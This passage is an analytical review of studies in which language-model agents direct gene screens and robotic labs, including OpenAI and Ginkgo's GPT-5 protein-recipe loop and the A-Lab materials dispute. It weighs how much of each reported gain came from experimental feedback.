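Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 1.7 more hits with real results than without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The abstract gives the gain as 0.8, which doesn't match the published averages.) The model had trouble following instructions. Each prompt listed the genes still available, but when the model received feedback, 45% of its proposals were for genes outside the list. These were real human genes, often from a sensible family, but they weren't in the data set. The model made no such errors in the first round, but they made up about 60% of its proposals from the sixth round on.

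The program replaced each invalid proposal with a random gene, so nearly half of the genes tested in these runs were chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed genes outside the list only 9% of the time. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have missed in-context learning because the models they used couldn't carry out their own plans.

Naming fewer unavailable genes can't be the full explanation. Without feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named unavailable genes 33% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 3%, yet they found almost the same number of hits, so invalid proposals alone seem to have had little effect. The newer model may also be better at reasoning or handling long prompts, and the study can't separate these improvements.

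### How far the result extends

In these runs, a program looked up each result in a finished data set, so the agent never had to wait for a real experiment, and no plates failed or instruments drifted between rounds. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed results could shrink the advantage. The data set is also public, and the models' training data may have included analyses of it. That could inflate the score for prior knowledge, but it would not explain why shuffling the results removed the gain.

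The agent's prompt also contained a hint. A program counted the first letters of the successful genes' names and listed the five most common prefixes. Genes with similar names often belong to the same family, so the program had already done some of the pattern-finding. Shuffling the results would scramble the hint too, so the control can't show how much the model would have learned without it. The version with a list of hypotheses did best, and its published prompt has no prefix counts, but it does include a summary of the side effects that the hits had in common.

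The win over the Gaussian process is weaker evidence than the control. Wainrib and colleagues deliberately chose a conservative baseline that treated genes as similar only if their proteins were known to interact, and they say that richer data would narrow the gap. They all work at Owkin, which has a commercial interest in such agents. The study is therefore good evidence that one recent model can use clean results on one kind of task, but much weaker evidence that language models are the best tool for it.

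### Do written hypotheses help?

The best-performing agent kept a running list of hypotheses about why some genes were hits. Each entry gave a proposed mechanism, the evidence for it, a confidence level such as high or low, and a status such as active, weakened or abandoned. The program added the list to the next prompt, which gave the agent a simple form of memory between rounds, and the model rewrote the list after reading the new results. In one run the agent started with seven broad ideas. After the first round it dropped its hypotheses about cell division, DNA damage and signalling enzymes, because none of the genes it had tested for them were hits. By round nine it had more than 12 narrower ideas.

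This agent averaged 2.1 more hits than the one that only saw results, but the list may not be the reason. The agent also saw which other features of the cell had changed when a gene was disabled, so it could group genes by their effects as well as their names. Wainrib and colleagues didn't test the list without this extra data.

Other tests of written reasoning have had mixed results. When Gupta and colleagues asked the model in their hybrid to write a reflection and a research plan each round, Llama 3.1 8B found more hits on all five gene data sets and Claude 4 Sonnet found fewer on all five. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested nine models on tasks where they had to identify the right hypothesis by experiment. Asking for explicit predictions led every model to make more of them but didn't clearly improve accuracy. Accuracy was strongly correlated (0.97) with choosing experiments that could tell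 the model's hypotheses apart, although with nine models the correlation can't show which caused which.

### Evidence from more CRISPR screens

Feedback might help on one data set but not on others. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,389 CRISPR screens, which use gene editing to disable or alter many genes and measure the effect on cells. They kept 20 of the more recent screens for testing and gave each method ten rounds of 100 genes. They removed the results from the prompt instead of shuffling them. This avoids misleading the agent, so it measures more directly how much the results help.

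Removing the results consistently lowered the language models' scores, but not by much. The table compares this with the earlier studies. Edwards and colleagues measured enrichment, the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice. The last column shows how much of each model's advantage over random choice depended on seeing real results.

| Study and model | Random choice | Without real results | With real results | Share due to results |
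|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3 hits | 54.1 hits (shuffled) | 53.1 hits | None |
| Wainrib and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 hits | 20.4 hits | 29.3 hits | 49% |
| Edwards and colleagues, GLM-5.1 | 1.0 times | 3.65 times | 4.00 times | 12% |
| Edwards and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0 times | 4.38 times | 4.71 times | 9% |

Recent models learn something from results, but on these screens about nine-tenths of their advantage came from prior knowledge. Learning from results accounted for a much larger share in the Owkin study, perhaps because hits in its data often belonged to the same gene family, or because its prompt contained hints.

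Edwards and colleagues also trained a smaller neural network, AssayFormer, specifically to use feedback. It learned from 1,349 past screens which genes tend to be hits together. They then trained it to predict the remaining hits in a screen from a partial set of results. In the final stage, it was rewarded only for hits beyond those that a version without the results would have found. In one test screen, its fourth batch contained eleven hits when it was given the results for the first 300 genes, compared with seven when it was not.

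AssayFormer reached an enrichment of 4.83, practically the same as the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 4.81. Language models did well in the early rounds and then levelled off, while AssayFormer started lower and kept improving as results came in. A hybrid in which a language model chose the first three batches and AssayFormer chose the other seven reached 5.67. The hybrid found about 28% of all the hits after testing roughly 5% of the genes.

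The nearest-neighbour hybrid and the agent with a list of hypotheses scored poorly on these screens (2.39 and 2.76). These scores depend partly on the language model inside each agent, so they are only weak evidence against the designs. The researchers, who work at the drug company Genentech, built both the benchmark and the winning method. Their 20 test screens were also replays of finished experiments.

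### Reacting too strongly

An agent can react to every result and still gain little from it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by tracking the beliefs of five recent models as results arrived, using seven data sets on proteins, chemical reactions, molecules and catalysts. A second language model read each model's written reasoning and estimated the probability that model gave to each option being part of the best design.

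Their test relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, an agent's belief after the next result should on average equal its current belief. In the yeast example with four candidate genes, gene W started at 25%. The noisy double deletion would raise it to 45% half the time and lower it to 5% half the time, which averages 25%. If the agent jumps to 80% instead of 45%, later results will tend to pull the figure back down. If an agent's strong beliefs regularly weaken as more data arrives, it has been overreacting. If they regularly grow stronger, it has been giving new results too little weight.

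All the models overreacted, most strongly to the first batch of results. Akke and colleagues corrected for errors in measuring the models' beliefs, which would otherwise make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. This fits the earlier reaction-chemistry comparison, in which MacKnight and colleagues suspected that language models gave too much weight to single good readings.

The models also stayed close to experiments already listed in their prompts. They mentioned exploring in 92% of the reasoning records and tried to act on it, but the experiments they chose were no more novel when they expressed a stronger intention to explore. Removing the history of results from the prompt restored exploration. Giving the models a statistical model's uncertainty estimates helped only partly. No set-up decisively beat the average statistical method across the data sets.

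*SciDesignBench* (2026) found a similar problem when models had 20 rounds of feedback from scientific simulators. Starting from an existing design helped the models in some fields, but in others they did worse than when they started from nothing, because the initial design restricted the search too much. Fields where the models had scored close to zero often stayed difficult even with the feedback.

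### How quickly models learn

The number of hits at the end of a run doesn't show how soon the agent found them. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the whole learning curve, which plots the best result so far against the number of experiments. Suppose two models run 30 experiments each. Both start with a design that scores 50 and then find one that scores 90, the first model on experiment 7 and the second on experiment 15. Their final scores are the same, but the average height of the curve is 82 for the first model and about 71 for the second. A laboratory that pays for each experiment would prefer the first model.

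The benchmark has 45 tasks from biology and ten from trials of teaching methods. A model proposes one design at a time, up to 30 in all, and receives a score for each. Among twelve models, the one with the best final score differed from the one with the best learning curve on 25 of the 55 tasks. *Introducing LEAPBench*, by Pareto, the company behind the benchmark, reports that on many biology tasks these two models finished within 1% of each other. The model with the best learning curve typically got there in 7 experiments, while the other took 15.

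Pareto also compared the models with a Gaussian process that used the upper-confidence-bound rule. The tasks hid what the variables stood for, so the language models had to learn from the scores instead of using knowledge of biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, beating the Gaussian process on 64% of tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B beat it on 11%. No model's win rate was significantly above 50%. The scores came from statistical models fitted to published data, not from new experiments, so the tasks may be smoother than real laboratory work.

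Telling the models what the variables meant made them worse on the biology tasks more often than it helped. Pareto closely examined six tasks where the most commonly published settings were not the best, and the models tended to stay with those settings even when the scores favoured others. This seems to conflict with Akke and colleagues, who found that models overreacted to data and showed no general attachment to prior beliefs. Both findings could be right, since a model might overreact on average and still avoid particular options. In one reaction data set, Akke and colleagues found that two models consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that attaches to a metal catalyst.

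Training may improve how language models use feedback. Edwards and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on records of a stronger model choosing genes, and its enrichment rose from 2.65 to 3.56. Further training that rewarded it for finding hits added only 0.13. They didn't report whether the trained model had become better at using results or had only learned more biology. Pareto trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards based on the learning curve, and the model improved on 14 of 21 tasks that weren't in its training. If a model that had learned nothing had an even chance of improving on each task, it would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

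## What happened when GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory for six months?

Most studies of how language models use feedback replay finished experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds and runs laboratory robots, had GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, direct real experiments for six months. The model designed recipes for making a protein, robots mixed them, and the model received the measured yields. Smith, Wong and colleagues reported in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (February 2026) that the best recipe made the protein for 40% less than the best published one. The recipe looks like a real improvement, but people changed so many things during the experiments that the study can't show how much of the gain came from feedback.

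### Making protein without cells

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells and growing them. Cell-free protein synthesis instead uses lysate, the fluid from inside broken-open bacteria, which contains the machinery that reads genes and builds proteins. Technicians add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts, an energy source and a buffer to control acidity. The mixture makes the protein within about a day. Researchers use the method to test new protein designs quickly, and drug makers use it to produce an antibody-based medicine.

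The ingredients affect one another, so a recipe is hard to tune by intuition. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the price of the ingredients becomes the main limit once robots can run thousands of reactions. The team chose superfolder green fluorescent protein, a standard test protein, because it glows green and an instrument can calculate the yield from its brightness.

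GPT-5's goal was to minimise the ingredient cost per gram of protein, excluding robots, staff and computing. The recipe to beat came from Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, which had been available as a preprint since August 2025. Their mixture cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams of protein per litre, or $698 per gram.

### The path of one plate

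GPT-5 designed its experiments one plate at a time. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells, of which 48 held known amounts of the protein for calibration and 312 held 78 recipes in four copies each. That left 24 for controls. Each well held 20 microlitres, and the lysate, DNA and a basic buffer took up nine of them. GPT-5 could fill the other 11 with any reagents on its list. A plate went through the loop as follows:

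1. GPT-5 wrote a file giving the volume of every reagent in every well. It also wrote laboratory notebook entries explaining its reasoning.
2. A validation schema checked the file. This was a set of rules written with Pydantic, a tool for checking data in the Python programming language. It rejected plates with the wrong layout, missing controls, reagents that weren't in stock or volumes the robots couldn't dispense.
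3. The team selected from the designs that passed. In Steps 0 to 2, a second language model playing the part of a lead scientist scored them. Steps 3 and 4 used a random draw, and Step 5 used a marking scheme written by human experts.
4. Ginkgo's software turned the file into instructions for the robots. One machine added GPT-5's reagents as tiny droplets moved by sound waves, and others added the buffer, DNA and lysate.
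5. The plate sat at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours. A plate reader then measured the glow, and a program converted it to grams per litre using the calibration wells.
6. The yields went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next plates.

Some designs didn't fit the required schema, so GPT-5 produced twice as many as the team needed. It never wrote instructions for the robots, because Ginkgo's staff wrote those protocols. Smith and colleagues say this restriction kept the model working on biology when it might otherwise have been debugging robot code.

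Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that each cycle of analysis and design took about an hour. Most of the waiting was therefore for the reactions. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, while others had only six hours with shaking because of the equipment available.

This was a closed loop, since no person chose the recipes, but it still needed many people. According to the paper, eight people prepared and loaded materials or did manual experiments, and six monitored the robots remotely. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people also chose the problem, the objective and the limits on the experiments (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

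### Steps 0 to 5

The paper calls each round a step. The results in the table are for 384-well plates.

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No data or example recipes | Some protein, noisy readings |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the reagents GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
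| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, computer, the rival recipe, fuller data, better DNA and lysate | Large gains in cost and yield |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from Step 3 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Human-written marking scheme for designs | Similar cost per litre, much higher yield |

In Step 0, GPT-5 relied on what it had learned in training. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that it was somewhat surprising to get any protein at all. But copies of the same recipe often gave different yields. GPT-5 wrote notebook entries criticising this variation, citing plates where the standard deviation exceeded 40% of the average. Ginkgo's staff then diluted several reagent stocks so that the droplet machine could measure them more accurately, and altered others to stop solids forming. They tested the new stocks by hand, and the typical standard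 deviation fell to 17% of the average.

Step 1 used the results from Step 0 and produced cheaper recipes with similar yields. In its notebook, GPT-5 kept suggesting reagents that the laboratory didn't stock. The team asked it to rank them, bought those that were for sale and made them available in Step 2 or Step 3. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in Step 2, but costs fell again and yields rose. Ginkgo's staff then switched to a different DNA template and improved how they made the lysate.

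The team made the most changes in step 3. It gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer with data-analysis software, and Olsen and colleagues' preprint with its supplementary material. The only experimental data GPT-5 had received before were the yields, but now it also got raw brightness readings, control results, reagent batch numbers, records of dispensing errors and actual incubation times. The team also started using the better DNA and lysate and stopped scoring designs with the second language model. In 384-well plates, many of the new recipes fell below the rival's estimated cost per gram.

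The team retested a varied selection of the best Step 3 recipes in larger wells and in 2-millilitre tubes. GPT-5 received the results from the larger wells. Step 4 used a similar approach to Step 3 and improved both cost and yield. In Step 5, yields jumped again while the cost of the mixture stayed about the same.

The scoring methods made no clear difference. Some of the best recipes came from designs that the second language model had scored low, and costs kept falling in the two steps with no scoring.

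### Three different totals

The recipes listed for the six steps add up to 28,008, but the paper gives their total as 29,527 and doesn't explain the difference of 1,519. The plate counts do add up to the stated total of 480. For the whole six months, the paper reports 36,000 recipes and more than 580 plates. About 100 of those plates must have been outside the six steps, and the paper doesn't describe them separately. With four copies of each recipe, 36,000 recipes would give 144,000 measurements, close to the "almost 150,000" data points the paper reports.

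The best figures for the loop itself are 480 plates and between 28,000 and 30,000 recipes, although OpenAI attributes all 36,000 recipes to the six rounds. Only Steps 3 to 5 took two months, though Scientific American gives that as the time for the work as a whole.

### How the cost fell from $698 to $422

Olsen and colleagues had tried to reduce only the cost of the reagents, and they cut it so far that lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the remaining cost. GPT-5's recipe was compared with theirs on total cost, which they had not set out to minimise. The table compares the two recipes, with the per-litre costs for GPT-5's recipe calculated from its published yield and costs per gram.

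| | Olsen and colleagues | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents, per litre | $143 | about $80 |
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,533 | about $1,200 |
| Whole mixture, per litre | $1,676 | about $1,280 |
| Protein made, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. The top six recipes in the new study contained 25% lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with 30% and 8.7 nanomolar in the rival mixture. The lower amounts were standard in Ginkgo's protocol, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose them. By the table's figures, these reductions account for 40% to 50% of the fall in cost per gram, depending on whether the higher yield is counted before or after them. The recipe and the improved lysate, which people made, still deserve some credit for this part of the fall, because they helped produce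 more protein from less lysate.

The rest of the saving came from cheaper reagents and a yield 27% higher than the rival's. The yield comparison is uncertain because Smith and colleagues took the rival figure from its publication and don't report making that recipe with their own lysate. Yields can vary a lot between laboratories. When Olsen and colleagues made nine older recipes in their laboratory, one with a published yield of 4.0 grams per litre gave 1.0, and another with a published yield of 0.7 gave 1.1. The yield of their own recipe varied less, with results from different sites within about 9% of each other. The 27% gap is larger than that, but the two teams also used different lysates, reaction volumes and calibration methods.

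The $422 figure also comes from tubes that people filled by hand, while the loop ran in 384-well plates. These reactions need oxygen, and more of it reaches the mixture in a tube. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in plates, barely more than the roughly 0.25 estimated for the rival. A recipe that cost slightly more in tubes, at $430 per gram, made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, where it would cost about $1,800 per gram. Its eight copies varied widely (standard deviation 0.38), so the size of its advantage in plates is uncertain. The highest of thousands of noisy readings is probably partly luck, so the repeat tests in tubes are reassuring.

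The team also tried one of the top recipes, which cost $466 per gram, on twelve other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Smith and colleagues conclude that the recipe may need further tuning for some proteins. Olsen and colleagues tested their recipe on 15 therapeutic proteins and detected all of them, although they adapted the mixture for proteins whose structure needed it.

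### What GPT-5 contributed to the recipe

Shetty said that seeing the first notebook entry written by the model was "the really wild moment", according to Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026). In the entries, the model analysed earlier results, pointed out surprises and proposed new hypotheses. One suggestion that has received particular attention concerned nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, which the reactions need. The ready-to-use form (triphosphates) was a major expense. Before seeing the rival preprint, GPT-5 suggested cheaper alternatives, including monophosphates, which the lysate can convert into triphosphates. Olsen and colleagues' low-cost recipe relies on the same substitution.

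Buntz considers this suggestion some of the study's best evidence that the model was doing more than searching through combinations. It does show that GPT-5 had useful knowledge of the chemistry. But three of the nine older recipes that Olsen and colleagues tested already used monophosphates, so GPT-5 could have learned the idea in training rather than from its experiments.

The cheapest recipe is also very close to the rival's, with the same ingredients except that guanine replaces one of the four monophosphates. Olsen and colleagues had already reported that guanine and ribose, a sugar, could replace it without reducing the yield. GPT-5's recipe uses about 80% less of the other three monophosphates and about 50% more ribose. Buntz reports that Michael Jewett, who led the rival team, told Nature that the two recipes were "broadly similar" and that it was hard to know how much his team's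 work had helped GPT-5. Other top recipes differ more. The one that did well in plates contains four ingredients that the rival's recipe lacks, including spermidine, a cheap compound that GPT-5 predicted would stabilise the protein-making machinery.

At the end of the study, the team asked GPT-5 what it had learned from Steps 3 to 5. It concluded, among other things, that spermidine and extra buffer raised yields. In Step 5, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre for recipes with spermidine and 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine, and if it mostly added spermidine to recipes that were already good, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Smith and colleagues say these conclusions are plausible but need further experiments.

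### Two flawed plates

The team found fundamental design errors in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 reduced the fixed amount of buffer in its design to make room for more reagents. The robots still added the full amount, so the wells held more than 20 microlitres. The team changed the schema to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well received only glucose and ribose from the reagent list, and the plate produced no protein.

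Jiao seems to have given Scientific American a different account of the first plate. She said that GPT-5 had set the volume of water below zero to try to fit in as many new reagents as possible, and that technicians noticed but ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume. According to the paper, however, the team discovered both errors after the plates had run.

Two plates in 480 is an error rate of 0.4%, but it applies only to designs that had already passed the schema, and the paper doesn't report how many failed. The rate also counts only badly constructed plates as errors, so it leaves out false explanations in the notebook and valid plates that tested poor ideas. It is good evidence that a model and a strict checking program can together produce usable experiments, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5 makes mistakes without the program.

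### How much of the gain came from feedback?

Step 1 offers some of the clearest evidence that feedback helped. GPT-5 found cheaper recipes than in Step 0 with less than a quarter as many attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain the gain, though the improved reagent stocks may have contributed. Step 4 is also useful evidence because both cost and yield improved with an approach the team describes as similar to Step 3's. However, Step 4 included about a third more recipes, which would have somewhat raised the chance of finding a good one.

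The large improvement in Step 3 is much harder to interpret because GPT-5 received the rival recipe, new tools and fuller data at the same time as the better DNA and lysate. Any of these could have raised the yield, and better lysate could have done so even if GPT-5 had repeated its old recipes. The team could have separated the effects by rerunning some Step 2 recipes with the new materials, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

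The study also has no comparison with another method. The main text doesn't describe a Gaussian process, another optimiser or a human team working with the same number of plates, and none of the supplement's headings mentions one. The team didn't report a random-label control either. Wainrib and colleagues could run one because they replayed recorded data, but it would cost far more with real plates.

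In the rival study, Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 recipes in about 175 hours of laboratory work, using statistical designs, a machine-learning program and their own expertise, and reduced reagent costs 15-fold. GPT-5's loop tested about 24 times as many recipes and had access to their result for its last three steps. Although the teams' different starting points and goals make the comparison imperfect, it suggests that the number of experiments mattered. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, seems to agree. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he credits running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many hypotheses, and says the model was not smarter than scientists.

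### Reception and independent checks

The study came out as a preprint, before peer review, and no one appears to have independently replicated it so far. All its authors are current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the work. Ginkgo has a direct commercial interest in the result because it sells the improved reaction mix, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), and R&D World reports that it also sells its robots and software to other laboratories. The rival study has since passed peer review and appeared in *Nature Communications*.

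Commentators have mostly questioned how much credit the model deserves, not whether the recipe works. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. Jewett was more positive, telling Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal" and that AI and automated laboratories could help develop medicines faster. Ginkgo Bioworks says the system works with "minimal human involvement", which is fair for the choice of recipes but not for the whole project. OpenAI acknowledges that people had to improve the protocol and handle the reagents, and that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system. Since the reaction mix is on sale and the rival recipe is public, another laboratory could now compare the two using the same lysate.

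## What have other feedback-driven systems found, and did the claims hold up?

Claims of discovery are harder to check than the yield of GPT-5's protein recipe. A team that reports a new material has to identify what its robots made and show that nobody had made it before, and a team that reports a new biological effect has to rule out other explanations. The best-known dispute over such a claim concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley.

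### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. People chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, selecting compounds that should be stable and survive in air.

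A model trained on published recipes then proposed up to five mixtures of starting powders for making each target, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed, baked and ground the powders and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software used that measurement to estimate how much of the product was the target. If no recipe gave a product that was more than 50% target, an active-learning program used the failed reactions to choose new starting powders. None of these programs was a language-model agent of the kind that directs the laboratory today.

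Soon after the A-Lab paper came out, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised its analysis on X. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then re-examined the data with their colleagues. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

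Their argument depends on how chemists identify a powder. X-ray diffraction records a row of peaks at the angles where the powder scatters X-rays. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, a chemist calculates the peaks that a proposed crystal structure would produce and adjusts the structure until they match the measured ones. A good match doesn't prove that the structure is right, because different structures can produce almost the same peaks.

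Most of the trouble came from disorder, in which two metals in a crystal share the same positions at random instead of occupying separate positions in a regular pattern. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it can't place a fraction of an atom at a position. It can therefore list the ordered version of a compound as undiscovered when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

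Leeman and colleagues found four types of error among the 36 products that the A-Lab's team classed as full successes:

| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated peaks fit the measured ones very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The product is correctly identified, but chemists had already reported it | 3 |

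Some products had several errors, and only one had none. The 36 include two that people finished by hand. The original count of 41 excluded those two but included seven products in which the target made up less than half of the material.

Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, illustrates the problem. If its metals were ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern would contain an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the proportions. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it measures 4.203, about a quarter of the way between them, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The robots had combined the right elements in the right proportions,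 but the product was a kind of mixture that chemists had studied for years. Five other products were probably lead-antimony oxides that chemists described in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have found a new material should also test whether known materials could explain the same data. Their own analysis is limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their alternative fits are definitive. But the missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄ doesn't depend on the details of a fit, and the records of the older compounds are public.

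### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, posted additional data in December 2023 and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach deserved a high-level publication. She added that until the software could handle disorder, a knowledgeable person would have to determine what such a laboratory had made.

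In *Author Correction*, later published in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar peaks. They removed one more compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. Outside reviewers assessed the re-analysis, and the original article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

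The two teams' conclusions are more compatible than they look. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), counts a target as made if the product is either the ordered or a partly disordered version. A product can therefore count among the 36 successes even if chemists already knew the compound. The claim that the laboratory can make most of its targets held up, unlike the claim of discovery, but the original team did the re-analysis and many of the samples contain large amounts of other material.

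Feedback also played a smaller part than one might expect in an "autonomous" system. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from recipes based on the literature, before the active-learning program had changed anything. The program improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had previously yielded nothing. It recorded which pairs of powders reacted and what they formed, so it could skip recipes that would lead to a known dead end.

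For example, the first attempts to make a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, passed through two intermediate compounds that were almost as stable as the target, which left only 8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom to drive the last reaction. The program found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. Of the 36 compounds in the table, this is the only one for which Leeman and colleagues marked none of the four errors, though they don't accept it as new either.

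The loop could change only what its designers let it control. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, and the usual remedy is to regrind the product and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature. The program couldn't start a second grinding, so people did it and obtained two more targets, including the disputed Mg₃NiO₄.

### The A-Lab with GPT-5

Ceder's group has since built a second version of the laboratory inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox, for materials that air would spoil. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it for 53 days at the end of 2025 to look for lithium halide spinels that conduct lithium ions well, as solid-state batteries require. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 of the later ones, and agents based on GPT-5 designed the other 263. People also sealed the samples for the X-ray measurements.

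One agent looked for odd results, proposed a cause and designed an experiment to test it. A second looked for patterns across all the samples and applied them to untried combinations of metals. After sample 289, a Bayesian-optimisation program gave the second agent 40 candidates to choose from.

The agents' records show a clear case of one result leading to the next experiment. Replacing some of the iron in one compound with indium had more than doubled its conductivity. The first agent proposed two possible causes, the new compound's lower lithium content or an undetected impurity containing indium. It designed a sample with the same lithium content but no indium, and the conductivity rose again, to nearly four times that of the original iron compound. The second agent then tried the same change on a manganese compound, whose conductivity rose about 31-fold. Fei and colleagues point out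 that other researchers had already published a similar manganese compound. GPT-5 may therefore have learned of it in training, even though its reasoning cites the laboratory's own data.

The headline result is weaker. Fei and colleagues report that the success rate rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 samples designed by agents (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had learned nothing, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the later group about 18% of the time. Most of the last 75 samples also came after the Bayesian-optimisation program joined, so any improvement can't be credited to the language model alone. None of the first 77 samples overall succeeded, but people had designed them partly to test the equipment.

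The team was more careful this time about what it had made. One of the best conductors contained 15% to 30% of other lithium compounds that are known fast conductors. The agents repeatedly tried and failed to remove these impurities without losing the conductivity, so Fei and colleagues conclude that the impurities were probably responsible for it. The agents also often explained their results by the ordering of metal atoms, but the laboratory has no instrument that can test these explanations. This ordering was behind much of the 2023 dispute, and the A-Lab still can't measure it well.

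According to Scientific American, the A-Lab now iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The glovebox campaign averaged fewer than seven samples a day. At a hundredth of that rate, a person would take about two weeks to make one sample, which seems too slow for a trained chemist. The magazine also reports that the laboratory is installing a furnace system that will follow reactions as they happen. Researchers currently see only the starting powders and the finished product.

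### Experiments that should fail

Leeman and colleagues had asked materials scientists to look for evidence against their own claims. A Tokyo laboratory has built this into its agent, SynAgent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), Takahara, Nishio and colleagues had SynAgent alternate between conditions it expected to succeed and conditions it expected to fail. It had to write down a prediction before each experiment and revise its account of the process afterwards.

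The task was to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. People chose the material, the surface it grew on and the measure of success, which was the ratio of two X-ray peaks. The ratio is high when lithium and cobalt sit in separate, alternating layers. The agent chose only the temperature. It ran 18 experiments, and three of them contradicted its predictions:

| Experiment | Temperature | Prediction | Measured ratio | What the agent concluded |
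|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 °C | Close to the best | 0.001 | The best temperature is below 600 °C |
| 2 | 700 °C | Failure | 35.6 | Good films need a temperature above a threshold between 600 and 700 °C |
| 10 | 650 °C | 0.2 | 54.9 | The threshold is between 600 and 650 °C |

The agent then tested temperatures just above 650 °C and got its best film at 670 °C, with a ratio of 61.6.

The second experiment is the best argument for the method. After the first failure, the agent wrongly concluded that it should lower the temperature, but every film it grew at 630 °C or below was poor. Because it was required to test a condition it expected to fail, it discovered its mistake at once. If it had tested only conditions it expected to succeed, it could have spent many experiments in the wrong range.

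However, the problem was easy. The agent had only one variable to set, and the team chose this material because materials scientists already knew how it depends on temperature. Eighteen films spaced evenly over the range the agent covered, 250 to 750 °C, would have been about 29 degrees apart, so at least one would have fallen in the 40-degree window where the best films grow. The experiment shows well how an agent can correct itself, but it doesn't show that the agent needs fewer experiments than a simple plan would.

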